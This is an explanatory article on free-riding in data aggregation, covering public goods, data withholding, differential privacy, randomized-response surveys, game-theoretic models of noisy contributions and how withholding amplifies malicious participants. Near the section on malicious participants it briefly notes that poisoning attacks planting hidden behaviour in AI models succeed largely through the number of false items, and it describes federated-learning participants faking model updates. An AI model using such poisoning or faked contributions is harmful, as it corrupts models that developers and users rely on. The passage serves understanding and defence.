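# Free-riding in Data Aggregation and the Incentive Schemes Against It

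## Shared results, public goods and the ways to withhold data

Data aggregation combines data from many people or organisations into one result, such as an average, a trained model or a list of known attackers. A person who contributes gives up some privacy, and an organisation that contributes spends money on collecting data or reveals something to its competitors. Those who contribute nothing can often use the result anyway. Withholding means contributing less than one could, and free-riding means withholding while still benefiting from what others contribute. If enough people free-ride, the result gets worse for everyone, including the free-riders.

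Suppose a clinic asks a hundred patients for a blood reading that rises with heavy drinking. It wants to estimate and publish the average so that any doctor can tell an ordinary reading from a worrying one. The patients are the participants, meaning any people or organisations able to contribute, whether or not they do. The clinic is the aggregator, which collects the contributions and computes the result. *A Game-Theoretic Study on Non-Monetary Incentives in Data Analytics Projects* (Chessa, Grossklags and Loiseau, 2015) analyses a similar situation, in which an analyst asks people for consent to use a private value already stored in a secure database and offers no payment. The only reward is the estimate, which also benefits people who refuse.

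Suppose the readings average 50 and typically differ from that by 20 (their standard deviation). The average of a hundred readings will miss the true figure by about 2, because the typical error is 20 divided by the square root of the number of readings. If one patient declines, the error rises to 2.01. That patient has kept an embarrassing number private and can still look up an average that is practically as good as before. If seventy-five patients reason the same way, the error rises to 4.

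The patient who declined avoided a privacy cost, which is the actual or perceived loss a participant suffers by revealing data. The patient could decline without penalty because the published average is a public good, meaning that one person's use does not diminish it and nobody can stop others from using it. Street lighting is the usual example. An aggregator can deny an excludable result to those who contribute little, or give them a weaker form of it. The clinic's average would become excludable if the clinic sent it only to patients who had supplied a reading.

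In game theory, a Nash equilibrium is a set of choices from which no participant gains by changing only their own. It can be a bad outcome for all of them. *Incentivizing Truthful Data Contributions in a Marketplace for Mean Estimation* (2025) gives an example in which contributors pay to collect the data they report. Whatever rules the marketplace adopts, a contributor does best to collect nothing when nobody else is collecting, so it is always an equilibrium for nobody to collect data. Among the hundred patients, the number who would contribute in equilibrium depends on how each weighs privacy against accuracy, and it is usually smaller than the number that would serve them best.

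### Four types of goods

Economists sort goods by two properties. A good is rival if one person's use leaves less for others, and excludable if someone can keep others from using it. Cole and McGinnis, in *Elinor Ostrom and the Bloomington School of Political Economy*, write that Paul Samuelson separated private from public goods in 1954, James Buchanan added club goods (also called toll goods) in 1965, and Vincent and Elinor Ostrom added the fourth category, common-pool resources, in 1977.

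| | Excludable | Not excludable |
|---|---|---|
| Rival | Private goods: a loaf of bread | Common-pool resources: a fishery, an open pasture |
| Not rival | Club goods: a subscription channel, raw data in their holder's hands, a model that only members can use | Public goods: national defence, the clinic's published average |

Many researchers can use copies of the same raw data without getting in each other's way, even though the law sometimes treats such data as private property. *Fair Data-Exchange Mechanisms* (2026) accordingly assumes that participants pay for each data point they collect and can then share it with any number of others at no further cost. Because the holder can still refuse to share them, raw data belong with the members-only model.

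Once the clinic publishes the average, it cannot stop patients from using it, even those who chose to withhold their readings.

The aggregator has some control over whether its result is a public good. Cole and McGinnis stress that the Ostroms distinguished the type of good from the institutions that people build to manage it. With data the two are closely linked, because the clinic could turn a public good into a club good by putting the same number behind a login. That would give patients a reason to contribute, but it would also keep the number from doctors whose use of it harms nobody.

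Charging for the result is also open to free-riding. *Suboptimal Provision of Privacy and Statistical Accuracy When They are Public Goods* (Abowd, Schmutte and colleagues, 2019) models a private company that buys the right to use people's data and sells population statistics. The company buys just enough data rights to satisfy the customer who values accuracy most, and everyone else uses the published figures for free. Because those other users pay nothing, the company provides less accuracy and more privacy protection than would be best for society. This is a theorem about a simplified market and was not tested on real firms, but the hundred patients free-ride in the same way.

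### Overuse and undersupply

People often call this kind of problem a "tragedy of the commons". In the strict sense, which comes from the ecologist Garrett Hardin, the phrase means the ruin of a shared resource by overuse. *The Tragedy of the Commons* (Hardin, 1968) describes a pasture open to all, where a herdsman who adds an animal keeps the whole gain from it but shares the damage from overgrazing with all the other herdsmen. Each one therefore keeps adding animals until the grass gives out. People also use the phrase loosely for any case where individually sensible choices leave everyone worse off.

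Data fit only the loose sense of the term. A thousand doctors can consult the clinic's average without wearing it out, and the danger is that too few patients will supply readings. The legal scholar Yakowitz (2011), in *Tragedy of the Data Commons*, nonetheless applied Hardin's phrase to anonymised research data such as tax, medical and school records. Yakowitz argued that each person gains by withdrawing their record, since they escape a remote risk of identification and still benefit from research on everyone else's. Yakowitz concedes in a footnote that the comparison with grazing is imperfect, because a herdsman depletes the pasture by adding animals and can add many, whereas a data subject depletes the pool by removing a record and has only one to remove. Yakowitz thinks vaccination is a closer comparison, because parents who skip the vaccine count on the immunity of other people's children.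 The phrase has stuck to data because the person who decides gets the whole gain while the loss falls on everyone, as in grazing.

Withdrawals can also do more harm than the square-root arithmetic implies, because the people who leave are seldom a random sample. Yakowitz cites a review by Khaled El Emam and colleagues of what happens when researchers must ask consent to use existing health records. The patients who refused were more often young, African American, unmarried, poor, less educated or healthy. Suppose sixty of the clinic's patients are healthy, with readings around 40, and forty are unwell, with readings around 65. The average is 50. If half of the healthy patients decline, the average rises to about 54, and recruiting more patients in the same way will not bring it back down.

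Data can, in a sense, be used up. *The Algorithmic Foundations of Differential Privacy* (Dwork and Roth, 2014) describes a mathematical limit on every method of protecting privacy: overly accurate answers to too many questions about a database will expose the people in it. So the clinic can publish only a limited number of exact figures about its hundred patients, and each one reduces how much more it can safely publish. Some critics go further and argue that the real tragedy is too much sharing.

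Underuse of data that somebody already holds is a different problem. The Open Data Handbook's *Tragedy of the anti-commons* applies the legal scholar Michael Heller's term to data that owners leave unpublished or overprice. A clinic that kept its average unpublished would cause such underuse even if all hundred patients had contributed.

Elinor Ostrom's *Governing the Commons* shows that local users often manage a shared resource successfully for very long periods, whereas Hardin thought that a commons needed either private owners or government control. Cole and McGinnis recount that the book's evidence was a subset of more than a thousand existing case studies found by a committee on which Ostrom sat. *Crowding Out The Noise* (2025), on users who join forces to influence an algorithm through their data, sets Ostrom's evidence beside Mancur Olson's pessimism about free-riding. But Ostrom's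 cases were mostly fisheries, forests and irrigation systems whose users could watch one another, so a hundred patients who never meet would find it harder to manage a shared resource.

### Ways to withhold, and the difference from sabotage

Participants can withhold in four ways. The plainest is to abstain.

Participants can also contribute their data but blur it. Chessa and colleagues let each person add random error to their value before releasing it, and measure the contribution by its precision, which is one divided by the variance (the standard deviation squared). An unaltered reading in the clinic has a variance of 400 and a precision of 1/400. A patient who adds random error with the same variance doubles the variance of the released value to 800 and halves its precision. A precision of zero is the same as abstaining, so participants can choose any level of contribution from full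 to none by adding noise.

An organisation that must gather its data first can collect less. In *Fair Data-Exchange Mechanisms*, extra data is worth less as the total grows, so other people's data is a substitute for one's own. A hospital that knows it will receive 400 readings from its partners can estimate an average with an error of about 1. Collecting another 100 readings itself would reduce the error to 0.9. Without its partners' data, those 100 readings would give it an estimate with an error of 2, where it would otherwise have no estimate.

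The last way to withhold data is to send invented data, which makes sense where the aggregator would notice if nothing arrived. In federated learning, participants train a shared model on their own data and send back only their changes to the model. *Incentive-Based Federated Learning* (2025) lists some ways to fake this work, such as returning the model unchanged or adding a small perturbation so that it looks trained. Training usually still succeeds, but the model is worse than it would have been, and the free-rider benefits from the honest participants' work without contributing any.

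Invented data can also come from a malicious participant, who sends false data to distort the result. A free-rider wants a good result without contributing real data, so a free-riding patient would make up an unremarkable value, say 50, which barely moves the average but makes it look better supported than it is. A malicious patient might report 5,000 and nearly double the average. In practice the two can be hard to tell apart, because the aggregator sees only the numbers and a careful saboteur will avoid a value as conspicuous as 5,000.

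People can also withhold data without free-riding. For example, a patient may refuse to share data for fear that an insurer will see it, and have no use for the resulting average.

### Differential privacy and the coin-flip survey

The fear of exposure is reasonable even when the clinic removes names. Dwork and Roth describe how a researcher found the medical records of a governor of Massachusetts by matching "anonymised" hospital data with public voter rolls. Published averages can also reveal a patient's data. If the clinic publishes an average of 50.0 for a hundred patients, and then 49.6 after one of them withdraws, anyone can subtract the new total (99 × 49.6) from the old one (100 × 50.0) and find that the missing patient's reading was 89.6.

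Differential privacy guards against this kind of inference by requiring that the output barely depend on any one person's data. The formal version that Abowd and colleagues use compares two databases that differ in a single person's record. For any set of possible outputs, the probability under one database may be at most e^ε times the probability under the other. Epsilon (ε) measures the privacy loss. At ε = 0.1, one person's record can make an output at most about 11% more likely, and at ε = 1.1, at most about three times as likely. A smaller epsilon means stronger privacy and generally a less accurate answer. According to NIST, the US standards institute, large technology companies and the US Census Bureau use the method.

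Differential privacy does not protect people from harm caused by a study's conclusions. Dwork and Roth give the example of a smoker whose insurer raises the premium after a study shows that smoking causes cancer. This does not count as a breach, since the study would have reached the same conclusion without that smoker. This reasoning reassures people who are deciding whether to take part, but it is also the free-rider's reason for staying out.

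A trusted aggregator can collect exact data and add random noise only to what it publishes. Participants who do not trust the aggregator can use local noise, adding random error to their own data before sending it. According to NIST, the collector in this local model never sees the sensitive data.

The oldest example, randomised response, needs only a coin. Survey researchers devised it in the mid-twentieth century because people gave evasive answers to embarrassing questions, according to *Randomized Response Surveys*, part of the documentation of the open-source privacy project OpenDP. *Randomized Response*, a set of notes for the university course CSE 163, uses the question of whether a student has cheated. The clinic could ask its hundred patients whether they drink heavily. Each patient flips a coin in private and answers truthfully if it lands heads. If it lands tails, they flip again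 and answer "yes" for heads and "no" for tails, whatever the truth.

A heavy drinker then answers "yes" three times in four, and anyone else one time in four. The ratio of those chances is three, so the survey satisfies differential privacy with ε = ln 3, or about 1.1. If 40 patients answer "yes", the clinic estimates that 30 of the hundred drink heavily, because the coins alone would produce 25 and each heavy drinker adds half a "yes" on average. The clinic learns much less about any one patient. Someone who thought a patient had a 30% chance of being a heavy drinker should raise that to 56% on seeing a "yes", so the patient can still plausibly deny it.

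The coins make the estimate less accurate. If the clinic treats its hundred patients as a sample of a larger population, truthful answers would give an estimate with a typical error of about 4.6 percentage points. If a trusted clinic collected truthful answers and added noise only to the published total, at the same epsilon, the error would be about 4.8. With the coins it is 9.8, and the clinic would need about 457 patients to bring it back to 4.6.

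## Why withholding private data pays

The clinic patient who declined to share a reading kept it private and lost almost nothing in accuracy. Chessa and colleagues model that choice as a game whose equilibrium can be calculated by hand. They build on *Linear Regression as a Non-Cooperative Game* (Ioannidis and Loiseau, 2013), in which people add noise to a private value, such as a blood reading, before an analyst estimates how such values vary with public characteristics like age. Chessa and colleagues drop the characteristics and estimate only the average.

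### The estimation game

Each participant chooses a precision L, from zero (refusing to share) to the precision of an unaltered reading. The analyst then averages the released values, weighting each by its precision. The variance of this average is one divided by the total precision of the released values, so even a very noisy value reduces it slightly.

Participants try to minimize the sum of their privacy loss and the inaccuracy of the average. Their privacy loss depends only on the precision of the data they share, and rises ever more steeply as that precision increases. The inaccuracy is the same for everyone, including those who refuse to share data.

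In the simplest version, the privacy cost is L squared and the inaccuracy cost is the variance. If the natural variance of a reading is scaled to 1, L runs from 0 to 1, and releasing an unaltered reading has the same cost as relying on an average no more accurate than one person's reading.

A participant who raises L by a tiny amount x pays about 2Lx more in privacy. The total precision T also rises by x, which lowers the variance, 1/T, by about x/T². Raising L pays until the two effects balance:

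2L = 1/T²

The hundred patients are all in the same position, so T is 100L. Substituting gives L³ = 1/20,000, or L ≈ 0.037. The variance of the average is then 0.271, and each patient's total cost is 0.273, nearly all of it from inaccuracy. Together, the patients supply less information than four unaltered readings would. In the clinic's units, each patient adds noise with a standard deviation of about 100 points to their reading, and the average typically misses by about 10 points, compared with 2 for unaltered readings.

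A planner minimising the combined cost would count the benefit of extra precision to all hundred patients, so the condition becomes 2L = 100/T², which gives L³ = 1/200 and L ≈ 0.171.

| | Precision of each | Variance of the average | Privacy cost of each | Total cost of each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium | 0.037 | 0.271 | 0.001 | 0.273 |
| Best for the group | 0.171 | 0.058 | 0.029 | 0.088 |
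| Everyone releases the true value | 1 | 0.010 | 1 | 1.010 |

Full disclosure is the worst of these outcomes because, with these costs, the privacy loss far outweighs the gain in accuracy. Even in the best outcome, the patients add noise with a standard deviation of about 44 points, and at equilibrium they add more than that.

The patients could agree to release at 0.171, but the agreement would not hold. A patient who quietly drops out saves a privacy cost of 0.0292. The variance of the average rises from 0.0585 to 0.0591, which costs that patient 0.0006, so the net gain is about 0.029. The other 99 also lose 0.0006 each, or about 0.058 together, which is twice what the dropout gained. Every one of the hundred can do the same sum. (The dropout would do very slightly better still by releasing a token value at a precision of about 0.0017, with noise 24 times as large as the natural spread.)

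Ioannidis and Loiseau showed that if the privacy cost grows as the k-th power of precision, the best precision for the group is n^(1/(k+1)) times the equilibrium precision, as long as that stays below the maximum. Here k is 2 and n is 100, so the factor is the cube root of 100, about 4.6. They also proved that the total cost at equilibrium is at most the same factor times the minimum. The actual cost ratio for the hundred patients is 3.1, and it grows with the pool, reaching about 67 for a million participants.

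### Larger pools

A participant alone in this game would release data at a precision of 0.79. When there are two, each relies partly on the other and releases at 0.5, which is more than a third lower. Their total precision is still higher, at 1.

Chessa and colleagues prove that this pattern holds for a wide class of cost functions. As the number of participants n grows, each one's precision shrinks towards zero, and the variance of the average also falls towards zero, but more slowly than the usual 1/n. The pattern also holds when people differ in how much they mind disclosure. With squared costs, someone who minds twice as much gives data with half the precision. Adding a participant never makes the average less accurate, even if the newcomer minds disclosure the most and everyone else gives less precise data as a result.

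How much slower the improvement is depends on the shape of the privacy cost. *Asymptotic Degradation of Linear Regression Estimates With Strategic Data Sources* (Roussillon, Gast and colleagues, 2021) derives the rates for regression, which reduce to the following for an average.

| Privacy cost grows with | Each participant's precision | Variance of the average | Participants needed to halve the variance |
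|---|---|---|---|
| (no privacy cost) | constant | falls as 1/n | 2 times as many |
| the cube of precision | falls as n^(−1/2) | falls as n^(−1/2) | 4 times as many |
| the square of precision | falls as n^(−2/3) | falls as n^(−1/3) | 8 times as many |
| precision itself | falls as 1/n | stops falling | no number is enough |

In the last row, the privacy cost is L, so one more unit of precision always costs 1, and no participant gains by adding more once T reaches 1, whoever supplied it. The total precision is therefore 1 whether there are two participants or two million, and the average is no better than a single true reading. (If costs are linear but unequal, only the participant with the lowest cost supplies anything.) Costs slightly steeper than linear help little. With a power of 1.1, halving the variance would take about two million times as many people. Linear costs are plausible.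 Roussillon and colleagues point out that when a contributor's value is an average of repeated measurements, precision rises in proportion to the number of measurements. The expense presumably does too.

The usual formulas for a study's sample size assume that the quality of each data point does not depend on how many people take part, so they underestimate the sample needed when participants choose that quality themselves.

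Changing how the analyst combines the values helps little. Ioannidis and Loiseau proved that, within a broad class of methods, weighting by precision gives the most accurate result even after participants have adjusted to it. Roussillon and colleagues report that later work found cases where another linear method does better, but only by a constant factor, no matter how many people take part.

Bassily, Donahue and colleagues (2026), in *Data Sharing with Endogenous Choices over Differential Privacy Levels*, reach an even more pessimistic result with a cost function that is standard in research on markets for private data. They make the privacy cost proportional to epsilon, the measure of privacy loss in differential privacy. The noise that gives a guarantee of epsilon has a variance of 2/ε², so the precision of a very noisy value is roughly proportional to ε². The privacy cost therefore grows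 roughly as the square root of precision, which means it rises fastest when a person first starts to share data.

Bassily and colleagues also use a plain average, which gives a very noisy value as much weight as a clean one, so adding a noisy value can make the average less accurate. In their example, three people with a privacy cost of 1 per unit of epsilon share readings with a natural variance of 1. When each person chooses their own noise, the average has a variance of 1.48. A planner would choose less noise, reducing the variance to 0.89. Their formula gives a variance of about 3.7 for a hundred such people, so the average gets less accurate as the group grows.

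People who stay out of this group do not receive its average, but they still have their own reading, which has a variance of 1. All three people in the example would therefore do better to leave. This is true even under the planner's noise levels, where each member's combined cost is about 2.

A large pool of self-interested people may produce an excellent average, a mediocre one or none at all, depending on how quickly the privacy cost rises when someone goes from revealing nothing to revealing a little. All of these papers assume a shape for this cost curve without measuring it.

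### Why somebody always contributes

In the mean-estimation marketplace described earlier, it is always an equilibrium for nobody to collect data. The estimation game has no such equilibrium, because if nobody contributes, the variance and everyone's cost are infinite, and any one participant could make both finite by releasing data, however noisy.

Chessa and colleagues note that the cost of having no average need not be infinite, only larger than the privacy cost. With the squared cost, a lone contributor's lowest possible total cost is 1.89 (0.63 for privacy and 1.26 for inaccuracy). Somebody will therefore always contribute if having no average costs more than 1.89, but universal abstention is an equilibrium if it costs less.

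The clinic's patients could easily fall below that line. Each patient knows their own reading, which estimates the average with a variance of 1. A patient willing to use that estimate has no reason to contribute when nobody else does, because a single blurred reading would be less accurate than the true one they already have. The game then has two equilibria, one in which all hundred patients contribute a little and one in which nobody contributes.

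Estimating more than one number has a similar effect. To draw a line showing how readings rise with age, the analyst needs readings from at least two different ages. If nobody else contributes, a single patient's reading leaves infinitely many possible lines, so contributing achieves nothing. Ioannidis and Loiseau find that nobody contributing is an equilibrium whenever the analyst estimates two or more quantities. They set it aside as "trivial" because the analyst can remove it by capping the noise, or by finding a few people who will contribute whatever the others do. If enough people contribute at the start to draw a line, and participants then adjust one at a time, they end up at the equilibrium where everyone contributes.

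Nobody in the estimation game refuses outright to give data, but this result depends on a different assumption, that giving the first tiny bit is almost no burden. *On non-monetary incentives for the provision of public goods* (Chessa and Loiseau, 2017) extends the game to public goods in general and makes the same assumption, so it finds partial free-riding, in which everyone gives something and most give very little.

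Chessa and colleagues assume that the effort of going through the consent process is negligible, but their equilibrium is sensitive to this assumption. With a hundred participants, someone who contributes at equilibrium is better off than someone who refuses by only 0.0014, about half a percent of their total cost. The effort of reading a consent form could easily outweigh that gain. If taking part carried a fixed cost of 0.01 on top of the privacy cost, only 21 to 23 of the hundred would contribute at equilibrium, and the variance would be about 0.45 instead of 0.27.

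### Whether people behave this way

The model needs participants who care about the average, know what their own contribution does to it, and act on the difference.

The middle requirement sounds the least realistic. At equilibrium, one patient's contribution reduces the typical error of the clinic's average from 10.47 points to 10.42, a change no patient could notice, let alone weigh against a loss of privacy. But people who ignore an effect this small behave much like people who calculate it correctly, since either way improving the average gives them almost no reason to contribute. They will not fine-tune their noise to 0.037, however, and a real population would more likely split into people who share and people who refuse.

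Participants also do not need to know much about one another. In the version by Roussillon and colleagues, they know only how characteristics such as age are distributed in the population, and precision still declines as the pool grows. Computing an equilibrium among thousands of organisations that each react to all the others is impractical, so Zhao and Chen (2026), in *Multi-Agent Privacy Game in Federated Learning*, treat the population as infinitely large. Each organisation then responds only to the average level of protection that the rest have chosen. An equilibrium still exists, and organisations that care more about privacy protect themselves more.

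Zhao and Chen also show that the results of such a model depend heavily on its details. In an alternative set-up from earlier work, organisations can add noise to their finished contribution rather than to the data or calculations behind it, and at every equilibrium they add none. This result is an artefact of the equations, not a forecast that organisations will stop protecting their data. Zhao and Chen tested their own model on regression problems and a standard collection of handwritten digits, using numerical preferences that they set themselves.

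The assumption that people care only about themselves has the most evidence against it. Economists have long studied voluntary giving in laboratory experiments that use money instead of data. In the standard design, each member of a small group receives some tokens and privately decides how many to keep and how many to put in a common pot. The experimenter enlarges the pot and divides it equally among the members. Each token contributed raises the group's total earnings but lowers the contributor's own, so a self-interested player gives nothing.

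Chessa and Loiseau acknowledge that this prediction often fails. In settings such as charitable giving, experiments suggest that people also care about having done their share, and theorists have proposed that they also want social approval. But Chessa and Loiseau also quote John Ledyard's warning, in his 1995 survey of the experiments, that anyone relying on such motives should expect an "eventual decline to self-interested behavior".

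That evidence applies only loosely to data. The decline happens over time, and a patient whom the clinic asks once for one reading may behave more like a player in the first round than in the last. A token also has a known value, while the harm from releasing a reading is uncertain and the patient cannot take the reading back. The estimation game already predicts that everyone gives something, so finding that people do would not count against it. A better test would be to ask people for real data, vary the number of other contributors, and see whether people give less as that number grows.

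Even a little concern for others would make the average much more accurate. If each patient cares a tenth as much about the cost to each of the other 99 as about their own, the marginal condition becomes 2L = 10.9/T². Each patient's precision rises from 0.037 to 0.082, and the variance falls from 0.271 to 0.122, most of the way to the group's best of 0.058. If concern per person stayed the same as the pool grew, the average would improve at the same rate as under the planner. Such constant concern is hard to believe in very large pools, since someone who cared a tenth as much about each of a million strangers as about themselves would give the strangers' combined interest 100,000 times the weight of their own.

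More direct evidence on how people treat their privacy does not fit the model neatly. Chessa and colleagues review a survey in which more than 90% of respondents agreed that privacy means control over personal information, and only about a quarter would accept money for theirs. People put a high value on their data in hypothetical questions, but in experiments where they handed it over, they did so for small discounts or free services. The privacy cost in the model could be based on either kind of study, and the choice would change the equilibrium.

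Other experiments in the same review suggest that how the aggregator asks for data can change people's privacy cost. Giving people more control over disclosure sometimes lowered their concern and led them to reveal riskier things. In another experiment, people could customise exchanges of personal data to leave out the parts they disliked, but they completed no more exchanges than before. The estimation game gives participants this kind of control and assumes that having it doesn't change their privacy cost. These experiments mostly concern trades, though, in which people gave data and got something for themselves, so they provide little evidence of how much people would give towards an average that everyone can use.

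### When a crowd makes each participant safer

In the estimation game, people have a reason to give less when others contribute. Others' contributions can also encourage people to join, because one person's data are harder to pick out of a larger group. Ghosh and Ligett study this effect in *Privacy and coordination*.

The analyst announces in advance how much noise they will add to the published result, however many people join. Each person's influence on an average shrinks as the group grows, so the same noise protects each person's privacy better. If a lone participant would have a privacy loss of ε, each of n participants has a loss of ε/n. People differ in how much loss they will accept, and they join if they expect a loss below their own limit.

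Suppose the clinic chooses noise that gives ε = 10, and every patient will accept a loss of at most 0.2. If all hundred join, each has a loss of 0.1. If fewer than 50 join, each has a loss above 0.2 and wants to leave. Everyone joining and nobody joining are both equilibria. Every patient likes the first at least as much as the second, so nobody has anything to gain from the others' sacrifice, but each needs to expect enough others to join.

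Ghosh and Ligett let the limits vary from person to person, and everyone knows the distribution but not the individual limits. Several equilibria can still exist. Adding more noise raises participation in the best equilibrium but lowers it in some of the others, so an analyst who adds noise to reassure people cannot be sure that more of them will participate.

In the best equilibrium, the share of people who join approaches 100% as the population grows. If the noise is heavy enough that the most tolerant people would join even alone, a large enough population has only that equilibrium. For example, if people's limits are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the noise gives an ε of 0.2, the formula predicts that about 99.8 of 100 people would join.

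Publishing a running count of how many people have joined would let each newcomer check that the crowd is already big enough to give them the privacy they require. This works only if someone is willing to be first, so nobody joins when ε exceeds even the most tolerant person's limit. Otherwise, Ghosh and Ligett show that the number joining grows in proportion to the population. A count also keeps participants from ending up with less privacy than they required. Without one they rely on an expected turnout, and in the example with ε at 0.2, the most reluctant person to join gets too little privacy about 1.75% of the time, even in very large populations.

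Two of their assumptions make cooperation easier than it would be at the clinic. They assume that people's limits are unrelated to their data, but concede that this may not hold for sensitive medical information. If heavy drinkers are the most cautious, a nearly full turnout can still leave out many of the patients who matter most. They also take the limits to be those of people who benefit from the result only if they join, as with personalised recommendations, so nobody can free-ride by abstaining.

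Free-riding comes back if the result is public. As the number of participants n grows, each one's privacy loss shrinks in proportion to 1/n, but the improvement that one more reading brings to the average shrinks in proportion to 1/n². For a large enough n, the privacy loss exceeds the improvement, and a self-interested patient stays out.

Bassily and colleagues combine the effect of the crowd with the freedom to choose one's own noise, still giving the average only to those who join. They distinguish three ways in which a larger group can affect its members:

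- The privacy cost falls as the group grows. This happens in federated learning when a cryptographic protocol reveals only the combined contributions, so that each person's noise also hides everyone else's data.
- It stays the same. This is the case when people add local noise and judge their privacy by what they themselves send.
- It rises, because every additional member is another person who might misuse the data or leak them.

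In the model, everyone joining a very large group is stable only if the privacy cost falls faster than one over the square root of the group's size. A planner deciding for everyone would want the whole group to share data even if the cost stayed constant or rose more slowly than the square root of the size. If all members have the same privacy cost, then in any ordinary Nash equilibrium either everyone joins or nobody does.

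Even in the most favourable case, where the privacy cost falls in proportion to the size of the group, people add too much noise. For a group of a hundred, with a natural variance of 1 and a privacy cost of 1 per unit of epsilon before group size reduces it, the formulas from Bassily and colleagues give an average with a variance of about 0.18. The planner's choice would give 0.018. Everyone is content to stay in the group, and they trace the gap to people choosing their own noise. If a coordinator sets one noise level for everyone and leaves people free to join or stay out, the group comes within a constant factor of the planner's result, whichever way the privacy cost changes with size.

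## How missing data helps malicious participants

Patients who add random noise make the clinic's average less precise, while malicious participants push it up or down. Malicious participants have little reason to stay out, because false data reveal nothing private, but honest participants do have reasons to withhold. When honest participants withhold, malicious participants make up a larger share of the pool and can push the average further.

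The argument holds for averages and for the general quality of a trained model. It does not hold for some attacks that plant hidden behaviour in AI models, because their success depends on the number of false items and hardly at all on the amount of honest data.

### The arithmetic of a shrinking pool

Suppose a pool contains 50 malicious participants and every answer lies between 0 and 1. The honest answers are spread evenly between 0.4 and 0.6, so the true average is 0.5, and every malicious participant reports 1. Each malicious report is 0.5 above the true average, so the pool's average is too high by 0.5 times the share of answers that are malicious.

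| Honest reports | Malicious share | Average | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 4.8% | 0.524 | 0.505 |
| 200 (80% withhold) | 20% | 0.600 | 0.525 |
| 50 (95% withhold) | 50% | 0.750 | 0.800 |

When 80% of the honest participants withhold their data, the error of the average grows from 0.024 to 0.1, even though the malicious participants have not changed their behavior. The damage also grows faster as more honest participants withhold. The first 500 to do so raise the malicious share from 4.8% to 9.1%, and the next 450 raise it to 50%.

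The median is the middle report when the aggregator sorts them by size. False reports have little effect on it as long as the middle report comes from an honest participant. With 50 honest reports left and 50 false ones, the median is 0.8 under the usual convention, halfway between the highest honest answer, 0.6, and the false answers at 1. One more false report would move it to 1.

Other ways of combining the reports also fail once half the reports are false. The aggregator sees two groups of equal size that disagree, and it cannot tell from the numbers which group is honest. *On the Privacy-Robustness-Utility Trilemma in Distributed Learning* (Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2023) notes that no method can in general guarantee any level of accuracy once half the participants may be malicious. The aggregator then needs information from outside the pool.

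This arithmetic assumes that the number of malicious participants stays at 50. It could fall along with the number of honest participants, since a saboteur gains less from distorting an average that people have stopped trusting. It could also rise if one person can open many accounts.

### Who stays and who leaves

Malicious participants can also distort a result by withholding data. In the earlier example, when half of the clinic's sixty healthy patients declined to send readings, the average rose from 50 to about 54, although no reading was false. If those thirty patients had instead sent readings typical of unwell patients, the average would have reached 57.5. Someone willing to lie can therefore usually distort the result more by sending false data than by sending none.

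The web provides one large case for testing whether honest participants withhold more data than others. AI developers gather training text with crawlers, programs that fetch web pages automatically. A site can ask particular crawlers to stay away by listing them in a file called robots.txt. *Is Misinformation More Open?* (Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao, 2025) compared 3,369 reputable news sites with 710 misinformation sites, using ratings from Media Bias/Fact Check. Among sites with such a file, 60.0% of the reputable ones asked at least one AI crawler to stay away, compared with 9.1% of the misinformation sites. Archived copies show that the reputable figure was 23% in September 2023, while the misinformation figure stayed below 10% throughout.

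Their counts allow the same calculation as for the 50 malicious participants. Misinformation sites made up 17% of the sites that were still running, but they would make up 31% of the sites left for a cautious crawler that skipped every site barring any AI crawler.

That is probably an upper estimate of the shift. A site that bars one crawler may admit another, and developers can ignore the file because it is only a request. The gap was also much smaller for active blocking, with 16.9% of reputable sites and 9.8% of misinformation sites refusing to serve pages to two crawlers associated with the AI company Anthropic. Most misinformation sites presumably write for readers and not to distort a model, so they are not malicious participants in the strict sense, but a model trained on the remaining data still receives a larger share of false content.

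The average can become more accurate when participants with poor data withdraw. Suppose 200 of the 1,000 honest participants misread the scale, so that their answers average 0.7 instead of 0.5. With the 50 malicious reports, the overall average is 0.562. If the careless participants withdraw, it falls to 0.529, even though the malicious share rises to 5.9%. If 200 careful participants withdraw instead, it rises to 0.576. A rising malicious share is therefore a poor guide to accuracy when the quality of honest participants' data varies a lot, and an aggregator that wants more contributions has to consider who they come from.

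### Why noise makes it worse

In the estimation game, every patient stays in the pool but blurs their reading, and the analyst weights each value by its precision. Suppose a malicious participant joins the hundred patients, submits a false reading and claims it is unaltered, with a precision of 1. At the free-riding equilibrium, the hundred patients supply a total precision of 3.7, so the false reading gets about 21% of the weight. At the precision that would be best for the group, they supply 17.1, and the false reading gets 5.5%. If all hundred patients released their true readings, it would get 1%.

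In the clinic's units, a false reading of 100, fifty points above the true average, would move the published figure by about 10.7 points at equilibrium and 2.8 points at the group's optimum. If honest patients believed the false reading was precise, each would gain less by contributing and would release even less information, raising the false reading's weight to about 25%.

The analyst could ignore claims about precision and weight everyone equally. This doesn't reduce accuracy when all the honest patients add the same amount of noise, and it cuts the false reading's weight to 1%. But the noise still makes a false reading harder to detect. At equilibrium the released values have a standard deviation of about 104 points, compared with 20 for unaltered readings. A report of 310 would therefore be no more unusual than a report of 100 among unaltered readings, and it would move the average by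 2.6 points instead of 0.5.

The coin-flip survey has the same weakness. After the clinic corrects for the coins, each "yes" counts as one and a half heavy drinkers and each "no" as minus a half. This averages out correctly for honest patients, but changing one message from "no" to "yes" moves the estimate by two people, compared with one for a false answer in a survey without coins.

For a survey of this kind with privacy level ε, that multiplier is (e^ε + 1)/(e^ε − 1), which is about 2.2 at ε = 1 and 20 at ε = 0.1. Stronger privacy (smaller ε) makes each message less informative about the truth, so the aggregator has to amplify every message more, including the false ones.

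The next table shows the average estimate of the "yes" share when the 50 malicious participants all send "yes" and half of the honest participants would truthfully answer "yes".

| Honest reports | No noise | ε = 1 | ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 52.4% | 55.2% | 97.7% |
| 200 | 60.0% | 71.6% | over 100% |
| 50 | 75.0% | over 100% | over 100% |

Abstaining and adding noise thus compound each other. The 50 malicious participants must make up 46% of the pool to push the estimate to 100% at ε = 1, but only 5% at ε = 0.1.

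Some of that power would be wasted because the survey is already inaccurate. With 1,050 participants, the coins alone cause a typical error of about 3 percentage points at ε = 1 and 31 points at ε = 0.1. In both cases, the false messages shift the estimate by about one and a half times the typical error, because the amplification enlarges the shift and the error equally. As the pool grows, though, the random error shrinks, while a fixed share of false messages still shifts the estimate by the same amount.

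Cheu, Smith and Ullman (2019), in *Manipulation Attacks in Local Differential Privacy*, proved that a cleverer survey design cannot remove the problem. Their results cover every protocol with local noise in which participants do not exchange repeated messages with the aggregator. If f of n participants are malicious, the best achievable error for a yes/no question is proportional to

1/(ε√n) + f/(εn)

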